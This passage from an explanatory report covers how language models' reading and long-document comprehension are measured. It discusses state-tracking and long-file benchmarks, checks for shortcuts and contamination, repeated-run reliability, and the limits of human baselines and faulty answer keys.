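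#### Results by model

Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal had four recent commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, write out the final values. All four did well on fixed and new values, but on adding and copying, their accuracy fell to chance once the lists reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The largest context windows hold a million tokens, so a lack of input space can't be the cause.

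They also tested smaller open models that were pretrained but had no practice on such lists. These models chose among five possible final states, so guessing would score 20%. Two versions of Olmo 3, each with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), did well on fixed values but reached only about 90% on new values and did worse on longer lists. No open model scored better than guessing on copying, at any length.

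To see how much a model's design matters, Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal trained models of 275 million parameters from scratch on StateBench lists of 8 to 256 instructions. Some were transformers, the standard design, which looks back over all earlier tokens. These did not fully learn copying even at the lengths used in training. On the easier tiers they learned those lengths but lost accuracy on much longer lists. Other models used Gated DeltaNet, a design that keeps a running summary and updates it at each token. They stayed perfect on the first three tiers up to 64,000 instructions and managed copying on lists longer than those in training, at best about ten times as long. The design therefore makes copying learnable. Ordinary pretraining did not teach it, though, since one of the two Olmo 3 models contains the same kind of component and still failed at copying.

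#### The same list in different words

StateBench presents each list of changes in six formats: computer code, spreadsheet entries, people moving between rooms, cubes being painted, lights changing colour, and an imitation of RULER that hides "magic numbers" in unrelated prose. The underlying changes are identical, so a model that had learned to track them in general would score about the same in all six.

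In the fixed-values tier, some of the small models that Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal had pretrained themselves scored near the ceiling in the RULER format and near chance in the spreadsheet format. This finding is limited to that tier and does not cover GPT-6, Claude or Gemini. The 7-billion-parameter models also handled long lists better in the RULER format, but their scores did not collapse in the same way in the spreadsheet format.

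The fixed-values tier requires no tracking, so the collapse must have another cause. The small models could find the first value of a variable in one kind of wording but not in another. This is a reason for anyone judging a model by a single long-text test to ask how much the score depends on the format. StateBench's main figures for the open models are also higher than a typical score would be, because they give each model's best score among the six formats.

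#### How much room the model has to write

An independent rerun suggests that the commercial models' failures have more than one cause. Jeonghoon Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, tested three of them on 30 newly sampled lists from each of the two harder tiers. Lee first limited each reply, including the intermediate steps, to 16,384 tokens, then gave the two GPT-6 models four times that limit and a higher reasoning setting. In another run, all three models could write and run a program.

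| Model, tier and list length | Correct (of 30) | Replies cut off | Correct with more room | Correct with a program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, adding, 32,000 tokens | 17 | 13 | not tested | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, copying, 32,000 tokens | 4 | 24 | not tested | 30 |
| GPT-6 Sol, adding, 32,000 tokens | 1 | 2 | 4 | 25 |
| GPT-6 Sol, copying, 32,000 tokens | 0 | 4 | 1 | 27 |
| GPT-6 Luna, adding, 16,000 tokens | 1 | 2 | 2 | 25 |
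| GPT-6 Luna, copying, 16,000 tokens | 2 | 0 | 2 | 24 |

On the addition task, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly added all 17 lists it finished. Its 13 errors were all replies cut off by the length limit, so its score reflects that limit more than its ability to add. The two GPT-6 models usually finished but still gave wrong answers, and a higher limit barely helped them. The original StateBench results for Opus may also understate its ability if its replies reached a length limit there.

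Lee also wrote documents in which five people repeatedly swap rooms, which is a form of copying. At 1,000 swaps, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave everyone's final room correctly in all five documents, without using a program. GPT-6.2 Sol and a Gemini 4 model got four documents right each, Grok 4.7 got one, and four other models got none. A single success is weak evidence, because in one document everyone ended up where they had started. Sonnet's success depended on writing out many intermediate steps, with a median of about 3,100 tokens for 100 swaps and 27,700 for 1,000.

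These results come from a preprint by one researcher whose company is developing its own method for the task, and five documents per length is a very small sample. They are still enough to show that at least one current language model can follow a thousand changes.

One reason writing helps is theoretical. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers before it produces a token. If a widely accepted conjecture in complexity theory is true, a transformer can't solve the copying task at every length in a single pass. Intermediate steps remove this limit because the model can write down each new state and read it back. But the theorem concerns lists of unlimited length, so it doesn't show why a given model fails on a list of 32,000 tokens.

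Research on the inner workings of models is consistent with these results. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, reports that models gather the relevant facts at the last token, once the question is clear, rather than updating a record of the situation as they go through a text. This should work well when the latest line states the answer, but it is poorly suited to a long chain of swaps, where almost every line may be relevant and the order matters.

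Small error rates also add up. If a model handles each change correctly with probability $p$, and one mistake spoils the result, the probability of getting $n$ changes right is $p^n$:

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37 \qquad 0.9999^{1000} \approx 0.90$$

A model that makes one mistake in a thousand steps would fail on most lists of 1,000 changes, but if it made one mistake in ten thousand, it would solve about nine out of ten. A model can therefore score near zero on long lists even if it handles each line very accurately, and a modest improvement per line could raise its score a lot. This assumes that mistakes are independent, which they may not be.

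### Long professional files

Real files combine all these demands and also require reading tables, charts and page layouts, which hold much of their content. A wrong answer can then come from misunderstanding the text or from misreading what is printed on the page. Two benchmarks from the second half of 2026 help to separate these causes.

#### XL-DocBench

*XL-DocBench* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,519 questions on annual reports, regulations, clinical guidelines, technical manuals and similar documents. The median length is 211 pages, and the longest set of documents has 2,303. A language model generated 3,550 questions, and 194 experts checked them against the full documents, marked the supporting pages and approved 2,104. The developers then removed the easier ones, so low scores partly result from this selection. Almost three-quarters of the remaining questions require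 evidence from more than one page.

The best system, which used GPT-5.4 with software that searched the file for relevant pages, scored 44.0%. Among models that received the document directly, Claude Opus 4.6 did best with 39.8%. Both models date from early 2026, and their successors may do better.

Five of the models took the test twice, once with images of the pages and once with text extracted from them. All five did better with text, by 2.5 to 10.4 points. GPT-5.4 gained the most, rising from 26.9% to 37.3%. Reading page images therefore lowered scores a good deal, but most of the models' errors remained when they had the text. Charts and tables were not the main difficulty either. With extracted text, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 39.5% on questions whose evidence was ordinary prose, 38.8% on those with tables and 43.9% on those with charts.

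The hardest questions required the system to keep track of a whole set of items, for example to rank all the entries that meet a condition, check whether a list is complete, or find what one list contains and another lacks. No system scored above 36.4% on any of these question types. A longer context window did not solve the problem. Kimi K2.5, with a window of 256,000 tokens, scored 35.8% on extracted text, only 1.5 points less than GPT-5.4, whose window is about four times as large.

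The documents do not contain the answer to 218 of the questions, and the correct response is to say so. These questions can inflate a weak model's overall score. GPT-5.2 with page images got 88.3% of them right but only 22.9% of all questions, which implies about 12% of the answerable ones. It evidently left most of those unanswered. The same calculation gives about 35% for Claude Opus 4.6 with extracted text and 41% for the best system. An overall score on such a test means little without separate figures for answerable and unanswerable questions.

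#### VELD-QA

A larger test from October 2026, *VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026), included the newest models. Paid annotators wrote 15,000 questions about 5,859 PDF files and marked the pages that support each answer. The questions are split evenly among charts, tables and pages with complex layouts. The chart files have a single page each, while the others average 102 pages. Nine models answered 1,452 of the questions, once with only the supporting pages and once with the whole file. Another language model graded the answers and gave half credit for partly correct ones.

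| Model | Supporting pages only (%) | All pages (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.7 | 79.1 | 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 81.2 | 78.9 | 2.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 80.2 | 75.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.0 | 72.0 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.0 | 56.0 | 18.0 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 73.9 | 53.2 | 20.7 |

The three strongest models scored 2.3 to 4.8 points lower when given the whole file than when given only the relevant pages. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, scored 18 points lower. Claude Opus 5.5 beats Gemini by 7.7 points on the relevant pages alone and by 23.1 on the whole file, so most of its advantage on whole files comes from handling the irrelevant pages better.

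For files longer than eight pages, the models worked through batches of pages and then combined their findings, so this is not quite a test of reading a long file in one go. The all-pages procedure itself may also have lowered scores. The one-page chart files require no searching, yet GPT-5.4, which the researchers tested separately, scored 5 points lower on them with this procedure than with the supporting page. Some of the small gaps in the table may have the same cause. If so, searching lowers the newest models' scores even less than the figures suggest.

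Most of the models' remaining errors occur even when they have the right pages. Even Claude Opus 5.5 missed about 18% of the credit when it had exactly the pages it needed. Tables were the main weakness. No model scored above 76.0% on table questions with the right pages, while the best score on complex layouts was 88.9%.

Sourati and colleagues tested whether the models had trouble reading the tables in the page images or reasoning about them. They gave GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash the same images plus a spreadsheet of the table, typed out by annotators. Accuracy on table questions rose by 13.2 points for GPT-5.4 and 14.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gain was largest for tables in financial reports, where GPT-5.4 went from 27.7% to 68.5%. Since the questions and pages were unchanged, the gain must come from having the table as text. The remaining errors could be failures of reasoning, although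 some may come from unclear questions or wrong reference answers.

VELD-QA contains only PDFs that began as digital files, with sharp print and straight lines, so its results can't show how well the newest models read handwriting or a faded photocopy. A model that scores 79% on whole files in VELD-QA could do considerably worse on an archive of scanned ones.

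## Checking that the text was read

A system can answer a reading question correctly without using the text. The wording of the question or the answer options may give the answer away, which researchers call a shortcut. The question, or a close copy of it, may also have been in the model's training data, which is called contamination. Five checks help detect these problems. Anyone who can run a model on a few hundred items can do most of them, and developers of newer tests often publish the results of at least one.

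### Remove the passage or the question

The simplest check is to ask the questions without the passages. The score should fall to what guessing would get, or to the score for always giving the most common answer if that is higher. Suppose a system scores 90% on a four-option test and 55% without the passages. Guessing gets 25%, so the share of its lead over guessing that it keeps is

$$\frac{55 - 25}{90 - 25} = \frac{30}{65} \approx 46\%$$

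Only the other 54% is clear evidence of reading. The system may have used the passages for the rest too, since it can look up a fact it already knows, but we can't tell from the scores.

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, ran this check on five reading tests, giving systems only the question or only the passage. On 14 of the 20 tasks in bAbI, a set of short artificial stories, a system that never saw the question scored above 50%, and on some tasks it matched a system given both. Each item in the Children's Book Test includes 20 sentences of a story, but systems given only the last sentence were about as accurate as those given all 20. On SQuAD, systems given only the question or only the passage fell further short of those given both.

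Small models still need the paragraph to answer most SQuAD questions. *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that four OLMo models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, answered only 2.4% to 5.8% of the questions correctly without it. The same models got 52% to 56% on SQuAD 2.0, probably because the prompt allowed them to reply "unanswerable", which is correct for about half of those questions. A larger model stores more facts and may answer more of the original SQuAD questions from memory, so it should be tested separately.

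A benchmark can test reading on some types of question but not on others. In *EpiQAL* (2026), which asks about documents on epidemiology, models' average exact match on factual questions fell from 78% to 12% when the document was removed. On another set of questions, models still averaged about 35% without it. Mistral Large kept more than half of its score on that set, falling from 64.4% to 34.7%.

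On a third set, two models scored no higher with the document than without it. *EpiQAL*'s explanation is that these models tended to select too many options when given a long document, and exact match gives no credit for a correct choice if a wrong one is added. This is more likely than the models having ignored the document.

For entailment, the equivalent check is to hide the first sentence and show the system only the second, whose truth it has to judge. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan et al., 2018) trained a simple classifier this way on SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs with three possible labels. The classifier chose the right label for about 67% of the items, twice what guessing would get. The paid workers who wrote the second sentences often used words such as "nobody" or "sleeping" when they needed a false one.

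Language models leave similar clues when they write test items. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) describes a BERT classifier trained only on the second sentences of human-written SNLI items. It correctly labelled 72% of SNLI's test items and 88% of the items GPT-4 had written. Developers who use a model to write questions, as XL-DocBench's did, therefore have a particular reason to run this check.

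*SEA-NLI* (2026), an entailment test about Southeast Asian cultures, may still be answerable from simple clues in the second sentence of each pair. Two Gemma models scored between 77% and 88% F1 with both sentences and between 21% and 29% with only the second. The paper compares the lower scores with 33.3% for random guessing and concludes that simple clues do not give the answers away. But a system that always gives the same one of three equally common labels gets an average F1 of only about 17%, so the low scores may just mean that the models mostly chose one label. A stricter check is to train a classifier on only the second sentences, as *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) describes, because it can learn clues specific to the test.

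On a multiple-choice exam, a tester can hide the question as well and show only the options. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) reports that models still beat guessing on MMLU and on ARC, a test of school science. Much longer reasoning barely raised these options-only scores. Training a model to reason improved its scores more with the question than without it, so better use of clues in the options is unlikely to explain most of the gains of reasoning models.

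If a question is meant to combine several passages, removing them one at a time can help check whether a system needs them all. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) cites earlier studies in which systems could often answer such questions from a single passage.

### Add a misleading sentence

A system may find answers by looking for the sentence that shares the most words with the question. One way to test for this is to add a sentence that resembles the question but concerns something else. In the first section, the passage about the Skerry light says its lamp burned whale oil, and the question is what fuel the lamp used in its first year. One could add, "The lamp of the Corran light used paraffin in its first year." The correct answer is still whale oil, and a careful reader would not be misled.

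Robin Jia and Percy Liang introduced a check that adds a misleading sentence to the passage in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017). They altered the names and other key words in SQuAD questions, made up a false answer of the right type, and combined the two into a statement. Online workers corrected the grammar, and the statement was added to the end of the paragraph. The average F1 of sixteen published systems fell from 75% to 36%. When the added words did not have to form a grammatical sentence, four of the systems averaged 7%.

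People's F1 also fell, from 92.6% to 79.5%, when Jia and Liang scored each question by the worst result among several added sentences, but only to 89.2% with one sentence chosen at random. Anyone repeating the check should therefore give the altered passages to people as well, and count how many of the system's new errors repeat the false answer. If most do, the system is matching words, but if the errors are of all kinds, the passage may have become harder to follow.

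Misleading text still affects more recent models, as Chroma's 2025 tests showed. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) describes recent work by another team in which a program searches for distracting text that makes a model fail. The text it finds still lowers scores sharply. Because the program looks for bad cases on purpose, the results are little guide to how often a model will go wrong on ordinary documents. They matter more if someone has a motive to mislead the model, as the other side in a lawsuit might.

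### Break the usual pattern

In many entailment tests, a second sentence that uses only words from the first usually follows from it. A system can learn this rule instead of learning what the sentences mean. Testers can check for this by writing a set of items where the rule gives the wrong answer on half and the right answer on the other half.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen's *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) introduced HANS, which tests whether a model judges that one sentence follows from another just because the words overlap. One item pairs "The doctor was paid by the actor" with "The doctor paid the actor". Every word of the second sentence occurs in the first, but the second doesn't follow. The second sentence does follow in half of the 30,000 items, so random guessing scores 50% both on those items and on the rest.

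After McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen fine-tuned BERT on a standard entailment test, it scored about 84% on that test. On HANS, it got nearly all of the items right when the rule worked, but only 4% to 16% when the rule failed, depending on the type of sentence. The two halves of HANS need separate scores because their average is not far above 50%, which would look like guessing, even though BERT was applying the wrong rule very consistently.

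The failure came largely from the training examples, which contained few exceptions to the rule. When McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen added sentences like those in HANS to the training data, the models did much better on the test. Developers now seldom fine-tune a model on a single entailment collection, so current models are less likely to learn this rule. HANS has also been public since 2019 and may be in a model's training data. A high score on the original items would therefore be weak evidence today, and new sentences written to the same pattern would be a better test.

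A test's layout is another pattern that can be broken. StateBench presented the same changes in six formats, and results for some small models varied widely between them. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) tests 21 open models on RACE and other reading tests and finds that scores depend on whether the passage comes before or after the question and options. It attributes this to the models processing each token using only the tokens before it, so when the options come first, the models process them without the passage. A lower score with this layout therefore points to a limit in the model's design and doesn't show that the model relied on a shortcut.

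### Write new questions

Developers submitted systems to SQuAD's leaderboard for years and kept the ones that scored well. Some might have been better suited to the quirks of that test set than to reading in general. New questions written in the same way can reveal this. If scores fall much further for systems than for people, either the old scores were too high or the systems depend on one kind of text.

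In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) built four new test sets using SQuAD's original instructions and pay rates. One used different articles from the Wikipedia list SQuAD had drawn on, as they stood in about June 2016. The others used New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of household goods. The researchers ran more than 100 systems from the SQuAD leaderboard on the new sets. For a human comparison, members of the team practised on 500 SQuAD questions and then answered about 1,000 from each set.

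| Source of the passages | New questions | Average change for systems (F1 points) | Change for people (F1 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 7,938 | −1.5 | −2.7 |
| New York Times | 10,065 | −3.8 | −0.1 |
| Reddit | 9,803 | −14.0 | −2.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 9,885 | −17.4 | −3.0 |

On new Wikipedia questions, people's scores fell more than the systems' did, so the systems' small drop probably means that the questions were slightly harder or the reference answers less consistent. Years of competition on one test set had not noticeably inflated the systems' scores.

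The systems did much worse on Reddit and Amazon. XLNet, the best of them, matched the human F1 of 95.1 on the original SQuAD, but on Amazon reviews it scored 81.7, while people scored 92.1. Reddit and Amazon questions required world knowledge about twice as often as SQuAD questions, but Miller and colleagues found that differences in the reasoning required explained almost none of the drop.

Systems that did better on SQuAD also did better on the other texts. On Amazon reviews, BERT's score fell by 11.9 points and that of an older system, BiDAF, fell by 21.0. Progress on the leaderboard was therefore real progress in reading short passages, though systems handled other kinds of writing less well than their leaderboard scores suggested.

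A new school exam is a rough version of the same check for current models. In November 2026, reporters gave three AI tools the English reading questions from that year's South Korean university entrance exam. The Korea Times' *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and the free version of ChatGPT answered all 28 correctly. The free version of Perplexity answered 27 and left out one because it could not read a chart in the PDF.

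Twenty-eight questions are too few to establish near-perfect accuracy. A system that gets 90% of such questions right would answer all 28 correctly about one time in twenty, since $0.9^{28} \approx 0.05$. The reporters also did not control which tools each system used, and a system with web access could find a published answer key. The result is still good evidence that current models can answer new exam questions on short passages, because three different products did so.

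### Look for contamination

One way to detect contamination is to search the training data for the test items, usually by looking for long runs of identical words. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown and colleagues at OpenAI searched GPT-3's training data and flagged more than 90% of the items in SQuAD 2.0 and DROP. The matches they inspected contained the passages but not the questions with their answers. This is much less serious, because the model could not have memorized the answers. A search should therefore cover the question and answer together, and someone should inspect any matches by hand.

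When a search finds copies, the next step is to score the other items separately. Brown and colleagues flagged 45% of the Winograd pronoun puzzles, and GPT-3 scored 2.6 points lower on the rest, so contamination could explain only a small part of its score. But a search can miss paraphrases and translations, and most developers of leading models don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't search it.

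Outsiders can instead compare scores on the public and hidden parts of a test. Miller and colleagues did this for SQuAD and found that scores on the published development set closely matched those on the hidden test set for all but three systems. The developers of those three had trained them directly on the development set.

Another method is to test models on text written after their training data ends. *OKBench* (2025) automatically generates multiple-choice questions from fresh news articles. People who checked the questions got 10% right before reading the article and 100% afterwards. The one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 scored 31% without the article and 59% with it. Most models with more than about four billion parameters got nearly perfect scores with the article. Memorized questions can't explain these results, so even fairly small models can find facts in a short, new text.

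The third method is to alter the items so that a memorized answer no longer works. In a passage from a well-known book, one could change a character's destination from Paris to Lisbon and ask where she went. A model that still answers "Paris" is answering from memory. A less drastic change is to reword the passage and keep the answer. *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* takes this approach with edited versions of passages from existing reading tests, and reports that models do worse the more the passages differ from earlier versions. Contamination would have this effect, but so would edits that made the passages harder, so researchers need to test people on the edited versions too.

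Rewording questions takes some care. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, had a language model write up to ten versions of each of its 236 questions. Fourteen questions had no acceptable rewording, so the developers left them out of the comparison. For two others, the model repeatedly failed to produce a new version, so the developers used a fixed rule to swap words around.

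### Ask the same question more than once

A model that passes all five checks may still answer the same question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next, because language models usually choose each token partly at random. One run on a benchmark therefore shows how often a model is right on average, but not whether it can be relied on for a particular question. That reliability matters to someone who wants to use a model to read contracts or patient files.

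#### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind released a test of this kind in November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 elementary prompts in 136 families, each with four variants of one task. One prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. To pass a family on the strictest measure, a model has to answer correctly on all 16 attempts, four for each variant.

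The top five of the 18 models answered correctly in 96% to 98% of single attempts. They scored 100% on a lenient measure that gives a model four chances. On the strict measure, they passed between 80.5% and 92.4% of the families, averaging 85.8%. The weakest model's lenient and strict scores were 80.1 points apart.

If errors were independent, meaning that one error made another neither more nor less likely, a model with 98% accuracy per attempt would get 16 correct answers in a row with a probability of

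$$0.98^{16} \approx 0.72$$

At 96%, the figure would be 52%. The top models did much better than this because their errors cluster. A confusing prompt is confusing on every attempt, and its variants tend to be confusing too. Suppose a model answers correctly every time on 95% of the families and 60% of the time on the other 5%. Its accuracy per attempt is 98%, since $0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 0.6 = 0.98$. It would almost never get 16 in a row right on the difficult families, because $0.6^{16}$ is about 0.0003, but it would pass all the others and score 95%.

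The same 98% accuracy can therefore mean a strict score of 72% or 95%, depending on how the errors are spread. Accuracy from a single run isn't enough to work out how reliable a model is, so measuring reliability requires repeating the questions.

These headline scores combine text and images. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less there than on text and symbolic tasks, so the combined scores probably understate how consistent the best models are on text alone. The text-only part tests little passage comprehension. It includes 32 prompts on manipulating symbols by a rule and 52 on following restrictions, such as instructions not to do what the model would normally do.

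The test was harder than a random sample of simple questions because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts in May or June 2026. An error rate of 2% to 4% on these prompts therefore doesn't mean that the models fail that often on everyday questions.

The test will also change. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* invites the public to submit, by 15 December, everyday questions that current models still get wrong. If Google adds them, later scores won't be directly comparable with the first ones. The announcement says that leading models improved significantly on the test in the six months before its release.

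#### Irrelevant text

A model can also be inconsistent even when its overall score barely changes. Zhang and colleagues placed about 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words before questions from four tests of knowledge and reasoning, including MMLU-Pro. They asked each question 20 times without the added text and 20 times with it, then measured how much the accuracy on each question changed.

Suppose the added words raise a model's accuracy on one question from 40% to 70% and lower it on another from 90% to 60%. The overall score stays at 65%, but the average change per question, ignoring its direction, is 30 points. The table shows this measure for four models on MMLU-Pro, along with the average drop on the tenth of questions whose accuracy fell most. Zhang and colleagues subtracted an estimate of the variation that repeated sampling alone would produce.

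| Model | Accuracy without added text (%) | Change in overall accuracy (points) | Average change per question (points) | Average drop in the worst tenth (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

DeepSeek's overall accuracy hardly changed, but it fell by about 16 points on the tenth of the questions with the largest drops. The drops were almost unrelated from one model to another, so a user can't predict them by looking for difficult or ambiguous wording. Accuracy was somewhat more likely to change, up or down, on questions that a model already answered inconsistently.

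Zhang and colleagues had a language model classify the errors that the added text introduced in GPT-5.4's answers to MMLU-Pro. It classified 61.6% as calculation mistakes and only 6.3% as solving the wrong problem, so misreading the question was not the main cause. The four models in the table also ran without intermediate reasoning. Even a low level of reasoning made GPT-5.4 much more stable. At a high level, it made almost no calculation errors but still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

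## Finding how high a score can go

To extrapolate from past scores, you need to know where they must level off. That limit is the ceiling, the score a perfect reader would get, which is below 100% if some reference answers are wrong. The human baseline is a poor substitute for the ceiling because machines have often scored well above it, and because it depends on how developers recruited and paid the people who took the test. A test can stop being informative before any system reaches the ceiling if the best systems score too close together to rank.

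### Where human baselines come from

The workers who set SQuAD's first human baseline earned about $9 an hour. For SQuAD 2.0, workers earned $10.50 an hour and had a minute per question, more than twice as long as before. Simone Tedeschi and colleagues report in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* that the best systems eventually beat the first human exact match score by 8.3 points and the second by 4.1, so neither human score was the highest possible.

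Wang and colleagues took the human scores for four of SuperGLUE's eight tasks from earlier papers and measured the other four themselves. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, at an average of $23.75 an hour. Each worker practised on up to 30 items and checked every answer against the official one. Wang and colleagues kept only workers who had done at least five practice items and scored at or above the median. Five workers then answered each test item, and the majority answer counted.

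Both steps lift the baseline above what a typical worker would score. Suppose each of five workers is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. The probability that at least three of them are right is

$$0.9^5 + 5 \times 0.9^4 \times 0.1 + 10 \times 0.9^3 \times 0.1^2 \approx 0.991$$

People who each score 90% can therefore produce a baseline of 99%. Voting helps less when workers make the same mistake, for example because an item's wording misleads them all.

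The table shows how much the procedure varied within SuperGLUE. The last column gives the best score among the five leading systems when Tedeschi and colleagues wrote their paper. Scores are F1 for CB, MultiRC and ReCoRD, and accuracy for the rest.

| Task | Who answered | Pay per hour | Items answered | People | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions on a passage) | online workers, vote of five | $23.75 | 100 of 3,245 | 89.0 | 92.4 |
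| CB (entailment from embedded clauses) | online workers, vote of five | $23.75 | 100 of 250 | 95.8 | 98.6 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | online workers, vote of five | $23.75 | 100 of 500 | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| WSC (pronouns) | online workers, vote of five | $23.75 | all 146 | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| RTE (entailment) | online workers, vote of five | $17 | 500 | 93.6 | 96.0 |
| MultiRC (questions with several right answers) | four native speakers, vote | not stated | all | 81.8 | 89.6 |
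| ReCoRD (missing names in news) | 2,257 online workers | $3.60 | all 10,000 | 91.7 | 96.4 |
| WiC (word senses) | individual annotators, average | not stated | 300 of 1,400 | 80.0 | 77.7 |

### Criticism of the human baselines

Tedeschi and colleagues argue that there is no real evidence of superhuman performance on these tests, partly because of what the human annotators were paid. The systems' largest leads over humans were on MultiRC, where the pay is unknown, and ReCoRD, where it was $3.60 an hour, so careless work by the annotators may explain part of those leads.

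Two tasks aren't enough to establish this, but it could change the overall result. SuperGLUE scores MultiRC partly by the share of questions on which a reader judges every candidate answer correctly, and people scored only 51.9%. Averaging this with their F1 of 81.8 gives a task score of 66.9. If more careful readers had raised that task score by 10 points, the human average would have been about 91.0 instead of 89.8. The DeBERTa ensemble that scored 90.3 in January 2021 would then have been below the human average.

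Another complaint is that on most tasks people answered only a sample of the items, while systems answered all of them. A random sample favours neither side, so this objection is weaker than it sounds. It does make the human score imprecise, though. On BoolQ, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in a score, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.89 \times 0.11}{100}} \approx 0.031$$

Two standard errors either way give a range of about 83% to 95% for the workers' true accuracy, which includes the best system's 92.4%. Even the perfect score on COPA is compatible with a true accuracy of 97%, which would produce a perfect score on 100 questions about 5% of the time ($0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$).

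The low human score on WiC probably has a different cause. The task is to decide whether a word has the same sense in two contexts, and the annotators got no list of senses. At a conference in Copenhagen in 2022, Tedeschi and colleagues asked 25 participants to judge six of the items. The majority agreed with the official label on only three. Officially, "fall" has the same sense in "Fall asleep" and "She fell to pieces after she lost her work", but 17 of the 24 people who answered disagreed. Six items are too few to show how common such cases are. If they are common, a system can get far above 80% only by learning the habits of the people who wrote the labels.

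In an appendix, Wang and colleagues call their human baselines conservative estimates of how well people can do, and say that the results depend on clear instructions and on the workers' effort and ability. While choosing tasks, they tried PAWS-Wiki, which asks whether two similarly worded sentences mean the same thing. They left it out because BERT scored 91.9% and their workers 84%. These scores are weak evidence that BERT understood sentences better than people in 2019, because BERT had far more training examples than the workers, as it did on GLUE's Quora task.

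Tedeschi and colleagues acknowledge that the criticism does not show that people are better, either. Low pay, brief training and faulty items lower the human scores, while voting and the selection of better workers raise them. The published figures aren't enough to determine which effect is larger. A forecaster can still mark a human baseline on a chart, provided it is labelled precisely, for example as "majority vote of five paid workers on 100 items".

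### Wrong and ambiguous reference answers

One MultiRC passage reports that the art collector Cornelius Gurlitt died at the age of 81, and a question asks how old he was. Tedeschi and colleagues point out that the official labels mark "At the age of 81" and "80 years old" as correct but "81" and "80" as wrong. Nobody could get this item completely right by reading the passage. Items like this limit the scores of both people and machines, and estimating that limit requires counting them.

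Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, made such a count for the 57-subject exam. Fourteen experts reviewed 100 random questions from each subject, 5,700 in total, and traced them to their original sources where they could. They checked whether the question and the options were clear, then whether exactly one option was correct, and finally whether the answer key marked that option. The reviewed set is called MMLU-Redux.

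More than 9% of the reviewed questions were faulty. This figure gives every subject equal weight, although some have many more questions than others. For the exam as a whole, Gema and colleagues estimate an error rate of 6.49%, or about 910 of its 14,042 questions. Virology was the worst subject, with 57 faulty questions out of 100, and the answer key was wrong for about a third of those 100 questions. Some chemistry questions had lost an option because part of the question was listed as option A. One econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that is missing. The experts sometimes disagreed about what counted as a fault, especially in virology and human sexuality, so the error rate is itself an estimate.

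It's tempting to subtract 6.49 from 100 and call 93.5% the ceiling. But a reader can match the key on a faulty question, by luck or because one of two correct options happens to be the official one. Let $e$ be the share of faulty questions, $m$ the share of those on which the reader matches the key, and $a$ the reader's accuracy on sound questions. Then

$$\text{score} = (1-e) \times a + e \times m$$

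Setting $a$ to 1 gives the ceiling, and solving for $a$ gives a model's accuracy on the sound questions. The table shows both results for MMLU, using the 92.3% that OpenAI reported for o1 in September 2024.

| Faulty questions on which the reader matches the key | Ceiling (%) | o1's accuracy on sound questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 93.5 | 98.7 |
| a quarter, as by guessing | 95.1 | 97.0 |
| half | 96.8 | 95.2 |
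| all | 100.0 | 91.8 |

If o1 did no better than guessing on the faulty questions, its score was less than three points below the ceiling. A much higher score on the original exam would be reason to suspect that a model had memorized the answer key.

Gema and colleagues looked for signs of this in the seven worst subjects. Models generally did worse on the faulty questions, as expected, but in professional law and formal logic they sometimes did as well or better on them. The researchers suggest that the models had seen these questions in training. But some of the law questions don't specify that US law applies, and a model that assumes it does may give the expected answer without having memorized it.

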